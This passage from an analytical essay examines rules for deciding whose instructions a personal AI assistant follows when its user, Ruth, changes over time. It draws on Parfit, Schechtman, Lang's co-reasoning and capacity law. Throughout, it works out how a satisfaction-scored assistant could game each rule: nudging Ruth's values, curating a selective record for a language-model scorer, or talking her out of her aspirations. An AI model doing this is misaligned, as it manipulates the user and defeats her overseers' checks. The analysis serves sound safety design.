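No condition in the table accepts the Ruth who read and rejects the Ruth whom the assistant nudged. Continuity, distance and weights each give the same result for both, and the rate cap rejects the Ruth who read and accepts the one who was nudged. A rule that required all four conditions would reject her in all three histories.

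Measuring distance from the original prevents a complete replacement. But it allows thirty changes, and the assistant needs only five of its choosing. The assistant can also get Ruth disqualified. If ordinary life has already changed 28 of her traits, then a new favourite radio station, a taste for olives and a forgotten phone number will take her past the limit. An assistant that would rather follow the fallback than a critical client has a reason to arrange all three. If it wants to keep an easy client, it can lower the number of changed traits by reviving an old taste, for example by playing her the songs she used to like.

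A rate cap mostly just delays an assistant that gains from changing its user. Suppose a converted Ruth is again worth 9 points a month instead of 5. An assistant that spends five months converting her can earn the extra 4 points a month for the remaining 115 months of a ten-year period, a gain of 460. The cap also disqualifies people whose lives change suddenly. A bereavement or a religious conversion can alter a dozen traits in a week, so someone could lose control of their money just after a bereavement, which is a bad time for that to happen.

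Weighting the traits works better if the designer knows which ones matter. The assistant will then look for low-weight changes that make Ruth easier to please. Her habit of reading statements and her memory of last year's complaint might count for about 0.005 each. Without them, she remains generous by every heavily weighted measure but no longer notices what the assistant does. The designer could raise those weights, but would have to think of each of these traits before the assistant finds it.

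### Where to draw the line

Parfit argues that no threshold could be correct, using a range of imaginary operations he calls the Combined Spectrum. At the near end, surgeons do nothing to the patient. A little further along, they replace a few of his cells with different ones, and he wakes up with some apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life and a new enjoyment of acting. In each later case, they replace more cells. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo as she was at thirty.

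The operations in the Combined Spectrum change body and mind together so that neither gives a reason to say he survives throughout. Someone could say he does because his brain continues, if the operations altered only his mind, or because his mind continues, if they replaced his cells with exact duplicates. In the Combined Spectrum neither continues to the far end, so it is hard to deny that he survives at the near end and not at the far end. Anyone who insists that every case has a yes-or-no answer must then believe that, somewhere in the middle, a few cells determine whether he survives.

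Parfit thinks it more plausible that the middle cases have no answer. He compares them to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with some of its old members. If the club's rules do not cover this case, we can know everything that happened without knowing whether it is the same club. He calls this an empty question, and if we answer it, we are only choosing how to describe the facts.

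Even if he is right about identity, the question of authority is not empty, because on the first of the month the bank either sends the money or does not. Somebody has to choose a threshold, as legislators choose a voting age. An arbitrary voting age does little harm, partly because nobody can change when a seventeen-year-old reaches it. But Ruth's assistant can move her towards the threshold or keep her just short of it, and may have an incentive to do so wherever the threshold is set.

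### When two people qualify

The condition that nobody else may be continuous with the earlier person is meant to handle branching. Suppose a machine scans Parfit and builds an exact replica of him, while the original lives on for a short time. Both men are psychologically continuous with the man who entered the machine, but they are two different people, so they cannot both be him.

Parfit imagines that he is about to die but that his replica will live for another forty years. On the ordinary view, this prospect is nearly as bad as death. Parfit thinks it is about as good as ordinary survival, because he holds that psychological connectedness and continuity matter, whatever their cause, and that identity itself does not.

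Experiments suggest that most people resist treating two people as one. In earlier work that De Freitas and Rips (2024) discuss in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, however, 70 per cent of participants agreed that a man whom a machine had sent to two planets at once had hugged his wife on one and his mother on the other. When De Freitas and Rips asked people to imagine being duplicated themselves, participants were more likely to identify with the copy if the original had died, and some changed back when the original came back to life. When both successors had an equal claim, fewer people accepted both after considering practical consequences, such as who would share a bedroom with the original's spouse.

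Branching matters for Ruth because the assistant could simulate her. Suppose it builds a model detailed enough to count as psychologically continuous with her. Under the Widest version, she loses her authority as soon as the model is finished, because she then has a rival. If the designer drops the condition about rivals, Ruth and the model are both principals, and the assistant can favour whichever is easier to please. The Narrow version avoids both outcomes because it requires memories to have their normal cause, which includes the survival of the person's own brain. This makes it the safest of Parfit's three versions to give to a machine that can make copies, although he thinks it is the weakest as a theory of identity.

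### Authority in degrees

If connectedness comes in degrees, perhaps authority should too. Parfit (1973) argued that continuity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and that the connectedness underneath it holds to a greater or lesser extent, as some relatives are closer than others. The simplest graded rule would blend the present and original reward functions, giving the present Ruth a weight w equal to c(0, t), the share of her original traits that remain.

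This removes the sudden jump at the threshold but leaves most of the assistant's gain. If the assistant changes only the five traits behind her giving, w is 0.95. Even if the original Ruth would score the new arrangement at zero, the blended score is 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, against 5 for leaving her alone. Nudging her scores worse than leaving her alone only if it changes 45 or more traits, so the graded rule mainly encourages the assistant to change no more traits than it needs to.

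Connectedness is also symmetrical, so a low count can support opposite conclusions. If the present Ruth shares only 20 traits with the woman who appointed the assistant, one could argue that she has little right to cancel that woman's instructions, or that the earlier woman, now nearly a stranger, has little right to direct the present Ruth's money. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* records the objection this leads to in bioethics: if an earlier document lapses once its author is no longer herself, it never applies in the cases for which she wrote it.

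Degrees are more useful for setting the scope of her authority. The rule could require connectedness of 0.9 before she can sell the house without a second opinion, and almost none for the shopping. The assistant then gains little where the requirement is low, and mistakes about large, irreversible decisions become less likely. But almost everyone falls below 0.9 eventually, and a woman of seventy should not need permission to sell her house just because she has changed since she was forty. The designer would have to update the baseline every few years, and the assistant could change her a little between updates until the changes added up to a large one.

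### The bodily view

A much simpler rule ignores Ruth's mind and follows her body. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that a person's survival depends on the body. Suppose a surgeon tells you that he is going to cause you terrible pain. While you are in pain, he will erase your memories, then give you apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and finally Napoleon's character. None of this seems a reason to stop dreading the pain. If you are right to dread it, you will be the one who feels it, even though nothing in your mind will have carried over.

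As Parfit states the bodily view, a person survives if enough of her brain continues to exist to be the brain of a living person, and nobody else has enough of it. The philosopher Eric Olson instead bases identity on the body's biological processes, and holds that our identity over time is irrelevant to practical matters such as moral responsibility. Gurba (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that any account of identity has ethical implications.

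Ruth's bank could approximate the bodily view with a fingerprint reader. The rule is easy to state and hard to cheat, and it excludes simulations and a nephew who has guessed her password. But it also accepts Ruth in all four cases, whatever has happened to her mind, so the assistant keeps everything it gains by changing her. This result is consistent with Olson's view, since he never offered identity as a guide to such decisions.

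Williams's argument is more helpful on how the assistant should treat the later Ruth. The original Ruth has good reason to dread the misery of any later Ruth in the same body, even one who shares none of her values. If an assistant makes the later Ruth miserable for the sake of the original Ruth's plans, as Derek's assistant did, it cannot excuse this by saying that someone else will suffer.

### What people mean by "not the same person"

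Parfit says he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him an obnoxious character. Most people seem to share his priorities, which suggests that a designer could use public opinion to set the weights for the traits.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Each participant read one version of what the operation changed, then rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim. Schwenkler and colleagues later repeated three of the versions with 183 people and analyzed the answers of 171. Both studies used a scale from 1 (complete or strong agreement that he is still Jim) to 7 (complete or strong disagreement).

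| What the operation changed | Strohminger and Nichols | Schwenkler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| He cannot recognise objects | 2.7 | not tested |
| He has lost his memories | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| He has lost his desires | 3.7 | not tested |
| He has lost his moral conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 |

In another experiment, Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 people how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality traits 52, desires 40, memories 39 and perception 38. Scores sometimes differed more within a group than between groups. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 per cent and losing the ability to recognise celebrities 19, although both involve recognising faces. If Ruth's rule used these figures as weights, the weights would differ less than one might expect. Losing empathy scored 64 per cent and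 losing enjoyment of rock music 29, so turning her against three kinds of music could count for more than making her indifferent to suffering.

The same pattern appears in families. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, about relatives with one of three diseases. They rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease, and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour. In a statistical model covering all three diseases, change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of seeming like a different person, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Loss of language had a small effect (0.15), and loss of memory had no measurable effect. The respondents were volunteers from online support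 groups, and the same relative rated both the moral change and the change of identity, so some of the association may reflect how hurt or estranged that relative felt.

The direction of a change also affects how people judge whether someone is still the same person. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, told 140 people about Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. Half were told that he went from kind to cruel, and the rest that he went from cruel to kind. On a scale where 7 meant that he was a different person, the first group averaged 3.26 and the second 2.61, a modest effect (d = 0.36).

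A second experiment, with 140 people, used Parfit's Russian nobleman, which brought it close to testing authority. Participants were more willing to say that the older man could release his wife from her promise if he had come to support giving the land away (2.85) than if he had lost his socialist ideals (3.63). Both averages are on the side of releasing her. Tobia offered participants only two positions: the nobleman is the same man and can release her, or he is a different man and cannot. Participants therefore could not answer that he was the same man and the promise still held.

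Critics doubt that such answers are about numerical identity. In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Starmans and Bloom argue that many of these experiments fail to separate identity from similarity. Schwenkler and colleagues tested this by repeating the Gage experiment and also asking how many people the story described. The direction of the change had almost the same effect as before (d = 0.39), but 92 per cent of those who read about a kind man turning cruel, and 93 per cent of those who read about a cruel man turning kind, said the story was about one person. When they repeated the brain-operation experiment, about nine in ten again counted one person, and the difference between losing one's morals and losing one's memories was no longer statistically significant.

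Everett, Skorburg and Livingston, in *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, reply that people treat the change as more than dissimilarity. Participants who imagined a partner losing their moral conscience felt somewhat weaker duties to that partner than those who imagined a loss of memory. Studies of children aged eight to ten and of Buddhist monks in India have also found that moral traits take priority. The evidence is less consistent on whether it matters if a person becomes more or less moral. One pair of researchers found that moral improvement disrupted identity as much as decline. In work by Everett and colleagues, a friend seemed more of a different person after becoming less moral, while an enemy did after becoming more moral.

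This last result is a strong reason not to build the weights into Ruth's rule. If people judge that someone is "no longer herself" partly by whether they like the change, the rule will give authority to the version of Ruth whom the judges prefer. In case A, she now puts her family before strangers. Her daughter may well think Ruth has come to her senses, while the charity's fundraiser may think she has become selfish. They could then sincerely disagree about whether she is still Ruth.

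Such judgments also do not show that people would take away a changed person's rights. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Joshua Knobe imagines Gage going to the bank after his accident, where nobody would refuse him his money on the ground that he is not Gage. People may even think of the same relative as both gone and still here. Urminsky and Bartels describe someone who says, without seeing any inconsistency, that she lost her grandmother long ago and that she visited her grandmother today.

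The experiments can justify a warning system. They indicate which changes a family would find alarming, and an assistant could ask someone independent to look into any large shift in Ruth's honesty or kindness before it acts on a major instruction. A false alarm would then lead only to a conversation with Ruth, whereas a rule based on the same judgments could wrongly take away her control of her savings.

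### How the rule treats Ruth

In case A, continuity gives the right answer. Ruth's views change over a year, but most of her mind carries over from each day to the next, so the donations stop.

In case B, the answer depends on which traits are on the list. Late in her dementia, Ruth may remember nothing of the day before, even if her temper and affections are much the same. If 60 of the 100 traits are memories of recent events and she loses them all overnight, only 40 carry over and the chain breaks. If only 20 are such memories, 80 carry over and she can still stop the payments. Either result is defensible, but Ruth might reasonably expect her doctors to have more influence over it than the person who wrote the list.

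In Case C, the electrodes may change Ruth's mood, caution and spending within hours. If that amounts to ten traits out of a hundred, the chain of psychological continuity is unbroken and the rule lets her spend the charity's tenth. Only the Narrow version could exclude her, because electrical stimulation of the brain is hardly a normal cause of a change in character. But Parfit's exclusion covers only changes that are both radical and unwanted. Ruth wanted the treatment, and whether she wanted to become a spender depends on whether she is asked before or after it.

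In case D, every daily step is small, so the rule accepts the nudged Ruth and the donations stop. The assistant gains the same 2 points as it would under a rule that always serves the present Ruth. The continuity rule accepts any gradual successor, so it adds protection only against replacing most of her overnight, which the assistant never needed to do.

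## Using the person's life story as the rule

A rule that counts traits gives Ruth's generosity and her taste for olives equal weight unless a designer weights them differently. Schechtman explains her objection to this kind of tally in *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview with the Finnish philosophy magazine niin & näin. She argues that continuity theories give every psychological link the same kind of role, although some events in a life are turning points and others are routine. Sometimes a person learns only years later that an event was a turning point, such as the stop for coffee where she met her partner. This suggests a different rule, under which Ruth's assistant obeys a new preference if it belongs in her life story.

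### From the same person to the person's own wishes

Schechtman's *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) contrasts two people who ask "Who am I?" Someone with amnesia wants to know which past is theirs. A confused adolescent knows their past but wants to know which beliefs and values are really their own. Schechtman calls the first the reidentification question and the second the characterization question, which she thinks philosophers have neglected.

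Ruth's assistant is closer to the adolescent's position. It can identify the account holder, but it has to work out whether the wish to stop giving is truly her own. Schechtman argues that a trait or action is a person's own if it has a place in the autobiographical narrative by which that person understands her life. This narrative is mostly implicit. Ruth reads a bank statement as someone with a daughter, a pension and a promise to a charity, without reciting any of this to herself.

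*Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (Mackenzie and Poltera, 2010) sets out Schechtman's two constraints on which life stories can constitute a person's identity. Under the articulation constraint, a person must be able to explain, at least locally, why she acts, believes and feels as she does. If a man is hostile to his brother without noticing it, the hostility still belongs to him, but less fully than the attitudes he can explain. Under the reality constraint, the story must fit the basic facts and remain open to correction. Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, believed during psychotic episodes that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts, and the reality constraint excludes that belief from her identity.

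Mackenzie and Poltera think both constraints are too strict. The man's hostility may be central to who he is even though he has no control over it. Saks's belief was false, but she does have such delusions, and she could describe her life accurately only after she accepted this. They conclude that Schechtman conflates identity with autonomy. They think a person needs some life story to govern herself, but that having one is not enough. This is a warning for anyone writing a principal criterion, because a preference can be part of Ruth's story even if she has little control over it.

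The reality constraint also checks less than it seems to. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and overlooks the need to interpret it. A bank can confirm that Ruth gave a tenth of her income for eight years, but not that she gave out of guilt, which is the part of the story that would justify stopping.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents another objection, that a life story is correct only if the events are already connected as it describes, so the story itself may add nothing. If so, a program could skip the story and measure the connections directly. But many of those connections lie in what the events meant to Ruth, and her own account is the main evidence for that.

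### Stories that other people tell

Schechtman later came to think that someone can be a person without telling a story about her life. *Staying Alive* (2014) separates the moral self, who can narrate her life and answer for her actions, from the basic person, who is a biological, psychological and social being from the start. Parents who sing to a baby see the baby as someone at the beginning of a life, and relatives of a woman with dementia let their history with her guide how they treat her. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, someone remains the same individual by living the same human life, which other people help to shape.

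This change improves the treatment of case B. In the interview, Schechtman says that dementia gradually diminishes the moral self but leaves the basic person intact, so people owe Ruth respect even if they cannot expect explanations from her. But this view does not settle whose instructions the bank should follow.

Bringing in other people also gives the assistant a way to influence Ruth's story. After years of daily conversation, it may know more of her history than anyone else, and she may turn to it when she forgets something. Schechtman insists that others cannot make a story about someone true merely by telling it. They can still affect which true events Ruth remembers and talks about.

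### When medicine changes the story

The bioethicist David DeGrazia holds that our numerical identity is biological, and in *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005) he uses narrative identity to discuss medical changes of personality. Suppose a shy woman takes an antidepressant to become more confident. Critics worry that the confidence would not really be hers. DeGrazia replies that people partly create themselves. He argues that her new confidence can be authentic if she chose the change autonomously as part of her own plan for her life, even if the drug did not uncover a confident self that was already there.

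Saks is a real example of someone who came to accept such a change. She long believed that medication undermined her authentic self. In Mackenzie and Poltera's account, she came to see that her illness was part of who she was and that the drugs allowed her to be the person she wanted to be. This took many years and the help of therapists and friends.

In case C, DeGrazia's condition clearly covers the treatment, which Ruth chose, but it may not cover the spending that came with it. She could adopt the spending afterwards, as Saks adopted her medication, but she would be deciding in the mood that the electrodes produce.

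### People who do not live their lives as a story

Galen Strawson rejects the whole approach in *Against Narrativity*, denying both that people typically experience their lives as stories and that they need to do so to live well. He calls people Diachronic if they naturally think of their present self as having existed in the distant past and continuing into the distant future. He counts himself among the Episodics, who do not. He remembers the water rushing toward him as he fell out of a boat, but has no sense that this happened to the self he is now. He argues that the past still shapes Episodics, much as practice shapes a musician's playing even if the musician doesn't recall any particular session.

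Taylor (2024), in *Spectator to One's Own Life*, replies that Strawson's evidence is his report of his own experience and his reading of various authors, most of them dead. Taylor points to people who have lost their narrative sense through combat trauma or borderline personality disorder and often struggle to make decisions, though he accepts that these cases are not conclusive. Mackenzie and Poltera compare Episodic life with Saks's psychotic episodes, when she felt trapped in the present. The comparison seems unfair to Strawson, who can make plans, keep promises and tell delusion from reality.

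A bank should accept Strawson's instructions even if he were the only Episodic, but it might refuse them under a rule that required a life story. Schechtman's own response to him suggests a weaker condition. She distinguishes recognising that one's past actions affect one's present rights and duties from feeling connected to the person who performed them. Ruth could meet the weaker condition by understanding that she set up the donations and what cancelling them would do, even if her earlier self now feels like a stranger.

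### A story for almost any change

Strawson also grants that almost any human life, however disordered, could be the subject of an outstanding biography with all the unity of a story. He adds that the life of a dog or a horse could be too. This is a more serious problem for a life-story criterion, because a test that almost every life can pass will exclude very few changes.

In case A, Ruth might say that she gave to strangers for years until her reading convinced her that her family came first. In case D, she might say that she did so out of guilt and has finally learned to look after herself. Both stories are coherent and consistent with the bank's records, and she can tell either one when asked.

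Ruth might also sincerely misremember, and come to recall doubts about charity that she never had. Strawson gives the example of John Dean, who testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon. Recordings later showed that Dean was right about people's basic positions but wrong about what was said in particular conversations, and Strawson sees no reason to think that vanity or self-interest explains the errors. Mackenzie and Poltera reply that all memory involves interpretation and that we can still tell accurate memories from false ones. In Ruth's case, the assistant has kept a record, which makes this easier.

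A stricter reality constraint could require the story to include the main causes of the change. In case D, Ruth would then have to know about the nudges and still endorse her new view. This would make the rule much stronger, but most of the added protection would come from investigating what caused the change rather than from the story.

### Scoring the story with a language model

To turn the narrative view into a formal rule, a designer needs a record of Ruth's life, a description of the new preference, a measure of how well they fit, and a threshold. A language model could supply the measure, since it assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The simplest score would be

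fit(x) = log₂ P(x | record) − log₂ P(x)

where x is a sentence such as "Ruth asks to stop her donations and save the money for her daughter". If the model gives x a probability of 2 per cent for a client it knows nothing about and 8 per cent after reading Ruth's record, the record makes the request four times as likely and the fit is 2 bits.

This score measures how well the record predicts a request, which is different from whether the request is hers. A diary full of missed appointments makes it easier to predict that a monthly payment will confuse Ruth, so her confusion in case B would fit well. A sudden religious conversion would fit badly, even if it was sincere. In case A, eight years of approved donations could make Ruth's first refusal look out of character, and a high threshold would then hold her to her old view.

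The designer could instead ask the model to write the most convincing story that leads from the record to the new preference, and to grade that story from 0 to 1 for coherence and accuracy. This method can accept surprising changes in preference, but a fluent model can explain nearly anything. To guard against this, the designer can also ask for a story about the opposite request. If the story for "stop the donations" scores 0.86 and the story for "double the donations" scores 0.84, the high grades mainly reflect the model's writing skill, and the designer should ignore them.

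The score also depends on who compiles the record. Suppose the record contains 1,000 of Ruth's messages, 60 of which express some doubt about giving, and the scoring model reads only 50. A random selection would include three doubtful messages on average. The assistant could instead select 50 doubtful messages, all of which Ruth really wrote. It could also prompt her to write more of them by asking each month whether she ever worries about her retirement.

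We can use the earlier example to estimate how much the assistant gains from this. In that example, nudging raised the chance of an easily pleased Ruth from 10 to 60 per cent, and the assistant scored 9 instead of 5 for serving her. Suppose the story test accepts the easily pleased Ruth 30 per cent of the time when the record is honest and 90 per cent when it is selective. When the test rejects her, the assistant serves the original Ruth and scores 5.

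| What the assistant does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Leaves her alone, honest record | 0.1 × (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5) + 0.9 × 5 = 5.12 |
| Nudges her, honest record | 0.6 × (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5) + 0.4 × 5 = 5.72 |
| Nudges her, selective record | 0.6 × (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5) + 0.4 × 5 = 7.16 |

The test cuts the gain from nudging from 2 points to 0.6 when the record is honest, but leaves it at about 2 when the record is selective.

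If the assistant also does the scoring, it both writes and judges Ruth's story. *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) advises researchers to develop an argument with one model or conversation and have another check it against the original sources, without inheriting the first one's reasoning and preferences. As a similar partial remedy, an outside model could read a random sample of a record that the assistant cannot edit, without seeing the assistant's summary. This would stop the assistant from choosing which messages the outside model reads, but it would not remove the messages that the assistant's own questions had prompted, or reverse the changes in Ruth that led her to answer differently.

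### Lang's Anchoring Problem

Developers are already proposing systems that would keep such a record. Gwern's *Guardian Angel* describes a personal AI that his start-up hopes to build, which would learn from its principal's corrections and logs. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) includes recommendation systems that aim for what users would endorse in the long run. Some philosophers call a model that encodes a particular person's values a "digital duplicate". DigiDan, an early language model of a similar kind, was fine-tuned on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and readers could not reliably tell its answers from his. Most people leave far less text than Dennett did, and the simulated participants in *PRISM-X* predicted individual judgements poorly.

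In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Benjamin Lang (2025) asks what such a system should do when the person changes. He imagines an adviser that learns about its user from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps online behaviour. It builds a digital duplicate of the user as she is and a projection of the person she aspires to be. It then gives the advice it expects to bring her closer to that projection. Both models can be revised, and the Anchoring Problem is how to decide when to revise them. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values the user started with and risks locking her into them. If it instead "chases the horizon", it adopts whatever she now says she aspires to, at the risk of indulging every excuse and passing mood.

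Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat dish her host has cooked. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Lang thinks there are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Possible signs | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| The models were wrong | She says she never held the value | Correct them if she offers good evidence |
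| Her values have changed | She says she no longer holds it, and feels estranged from it | Revise them |
| She is giving in to temptation or does not know herself | She feels torn, or feels she has betrayed herself | Question her before revising anything |

The third is the hardest to identify, because someone making excuses may say exactly what a person with new values would say. Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes weakness of will as a conflict between a dominant outlook, which the person endorses on reflection, and a subordinate one, which she acts on anyway. The adviser should support the dominant outlook by default. But the subordinate one may be a better outlook that she does not yet understand, as when Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong.

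Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user must give each other reasons. If the user's values seem to have changed, she has to explain why the adviser should believe they have, though she need not prove that the new values are good. The more abrupt, important and poorly motivated the change, the more explanation the adviser may ask for. The adviser never forces or forbids a choice, but it can decline to revise its models until the user makes a good enough case, and it leaves them unchanged if the evidence is unclear.

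Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, argues against personalising moral advisers, and Lang quotes his objection that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Co-reasoning answers this worry about the fit score by leaving the decision to the person. If Ruth surprises everyone in case A, people still listen to her, and a low score does not settle the question.

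### Whether co-reasoning withstands a persuasive adviser

Lang recognises that an adviser may influence the values it is trying to learn, which he calls the Interference Problem. People tend to trust machines too readily, so Ruth might accept a false claim about herself and then make it true by acting on it. He suggests that advisers stick to plainly worded factual answers by default, and notes that isolated or impressionable users are at greater risk.

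Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that the adviser has far more power in the conversation than the user. It can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier, and she may find this hard to resist. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepts this description but argues that she ought to find it hard to resist, just as she ought to if thirty close friends and relatives all told her the same thing.

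But each of the thirty friends is a separate witness who might disagree, whereas one adviser selected the 132 occasions. Every change of mind is also an outlier when someone first voices it. In case A, an honest adviser with a perfect memory could wear Ruth down just because she had agreed with her old self so often.

Case D is worse for Lang's method because his three explanations do not include the adviser causing the change. The nudged Ruth says that she no longer cares about the charity. She feels estranged from her former self, who did, and isn't torn, so by Lang's signs her values have changed and the adviser should revise its models. Since no single step was abrupt, the adviser never had grounds to ask for much explanation.

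The adviser's aim can be abused in the same way. Suppose Ruth aspires to give 10 per cent of her income and gives 4. Helping her to give 8 would narrow the gap from six points to two, but persuading her that she only ever aspired to give 4 would close it completely. The duty to give reasons is the main obstacle to this, but a persuasive adviser is good at giving reasons. Lang wants his adviser to be a competent partner in every area of philosophy, and that competence would also make it very good at helping Ruth explain why she has changed.

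Lang replies to Queloz that outsiders could not easily steer such an adviser, because it would take in information only from its user. That restriction guards against a nephew or an advertiser, but not against an adviser that is itself scored on Ruth's satisfaction. Lang treats getting companies to follow his design as a separate matter. His method therefore describes well how an honest adviser should treat someone who changes, but it needs outside protection against a dishonest one. Lang agrees with Queloz that the public should be able to contest the norms such advisers use. For Ruth, this could mean letting someone other than the assistant challenge its decision to accept a change.

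### Ruth's four stories

The narrative rule works best in case A. Ruth can say what she read, whom she argued with and why she now puts her family first, so the donations stop. A language model's fit score might be wrong at first, but a conversation of the kind Lang describes would probably correct it.

In case B, Ruth cannot explain her wish or connect it with the instruction she gave. Under Schechtman's original constraints, the donations continue. Schechtman's later view leaves more of the decision to the people who know Ruth, who could reasonably continue the donations for the sake of the life she had led or stop them because they upset her. Lang leaves users who cannot sustain a long discussion to future work.

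In Case C, the rule lets Ruth stop the donations if she understands that the stimulation lifted her mood and, over time, comes to accept the spending as part of the life she wants. If she can say only that she feels wonderful, her earlier instruction stands. Either verdict is defensible, and under this rule it at least depends on something about Ruth.

In case D, Ruth tells a coherent story about learning to look after herself, and every checkable fact in it is true. She therefore satisfies the rule, and the donations stop. The assistant may even have suggested the story to her through a series of helpful questions.

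## Using the law's tests of capacity as the rule

Judges and doctors deal every day with people who have changed, and they seldom need a life story or a tally of traits. If Ruth's daughter disputed the order to stop the donations, an English judge would assume that the account holder is still Ruth and ask whether she can make this decision. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Someone who lacks it keeps her name, her marriage and her savings, and loses only the power to decide that matter. The judge can therefore settle whose instruction counts without a theory of personal identity.

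### What the tests ask

In England and Wales the test comes from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. To make a decision, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice by any means. As a rule for Ruth's assistant, this becomes

capacity(d, t) = U · R · W · M

Each factor is 1 if Ruth has that ability for decision d at time t and 0 if she does not, so a single failure makes the product 0. The original Ruth, p₀, does not appear in the formula. The history h matters only because the failure has to result from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, so a healthy person passes the test even if somebody has charmed her into the decision.

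For the donations, the relevant information is roughly who receives the money, how much, and what will happen if the payments stop or continue. Ruth needs to retain it only long enough to decide. Before concluding that she cannot understand it, an assessor has to try explaining it in a way that suits her, in simple language or with pictures if necessary.

Under the Act, Ruth is also presumed to have capacity, and anyone who disputes this must show on the balance of probabilities that she lacks it. An unwise decision is not enough to show this. Whether Ruth gives away half her income or none of it, her daughter's opinion that the choice is foolish does not prove that she lacks capacity.

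Capacity for one decision does not imply capacity for another. The charity Mind, in its guide *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, explains that someone may be able to make simple choices but not decide whether to move into a care home. Ruth might have capacity to stop a monthly payment but not to sell her house. She might also have capacity for both decisions in the morning but for neither when she is exhausted.

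American doctors usually assess four abilities that Appelbaum and Grisso (1988) set out in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, and reasoning with the information. These overlap with the English test, as Owen (2013) notes, but the Act does not list appreciation separately. A patient may lack appreciation because she does not believe she has gangrene, even if she can repeat everything a doctor told her about it.

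*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) opens with a 75-year-old woman who has a gangrenous foot. She refuses an amputation because she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor has known her for years and thinks she has become confused and perhaps depressed. An assessor would want to know whether she believes the gangrene could kill her. If she does, and can explain how that bears on her choice, she may refuse the operation even if nobody else would.

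### How often assessors agree

In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease*, Marson and colleagues (1997) had five experienced doctors watch videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. The doctors judged separately whether each person could consent to treatment. Their agreement was 98 per cent for the healthy group but only 56 per cent for the patients.

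Some of that agreement would happen by luck, which a statistic called kappa takes into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two doctors each passed 70 per cent of patients at random, they would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agreed 64 per cent of the time, kappa would be 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. Marson and colleagues found this value for the Alzheimer's patients, and it was not significantly better than chance.

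Doctors agree more often about capacity when they apply specific legal standards. *Understanding competency standards*, from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes later work in which experienced doctors using such standards agreed in more than three quarters of dementia cases. The review *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* covered 20 studies and concluded that capacity can be assessed reliably, although the share of patients with capacity varied widely with the setting, the decision and the method.

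Ordinary hospital care is less exacting. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, followed 195 consecutive patients on a medical ward. Of these, 38 were unconscious or severely impaired, and a senior psychiatrist judged 14 of the others incapable of consenting. Experienced ward clinicians identified only 8 of those 14 (57.1 per cent), but they rarely judged a patient incapable when the psychiatrist had not.

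Assessors could agree perfectly and still be wrong. MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence*, point out that there is no gold standard for checking assessors' judgements, and cite evidence that doctors' own values affect them. If five doctors all distrust people who give money away, they will agree about Ruth for a bad reason.

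A numerical score would suit a program better, and the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment supplies one for each of the four abilities. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, gave it to 30 patients and 30 healthy people. Out of 6 points for understanding, the patients averaged 5.08 and the healthy people 5.50, and the groups did not differ significantly on the other three abilities. But the test has no validated pass mark, so any threshold written into the assistant would be invented, and the test's designers advise against using the scores alone to decide who has capacity.

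Language models can already imitate an expert panel fairly well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) gave three models from late 2025 written summaries of 234 cases that Turkish courts had sent to medical boards. Agreement with the boards ranged from κ = 0.60 to 0.73, and the most accurate model matched them in 86.3 per cent of cases. The boards recommended full guardianship in 65.8 per cent of cases, so a program that always recommended it would have matched them that often.

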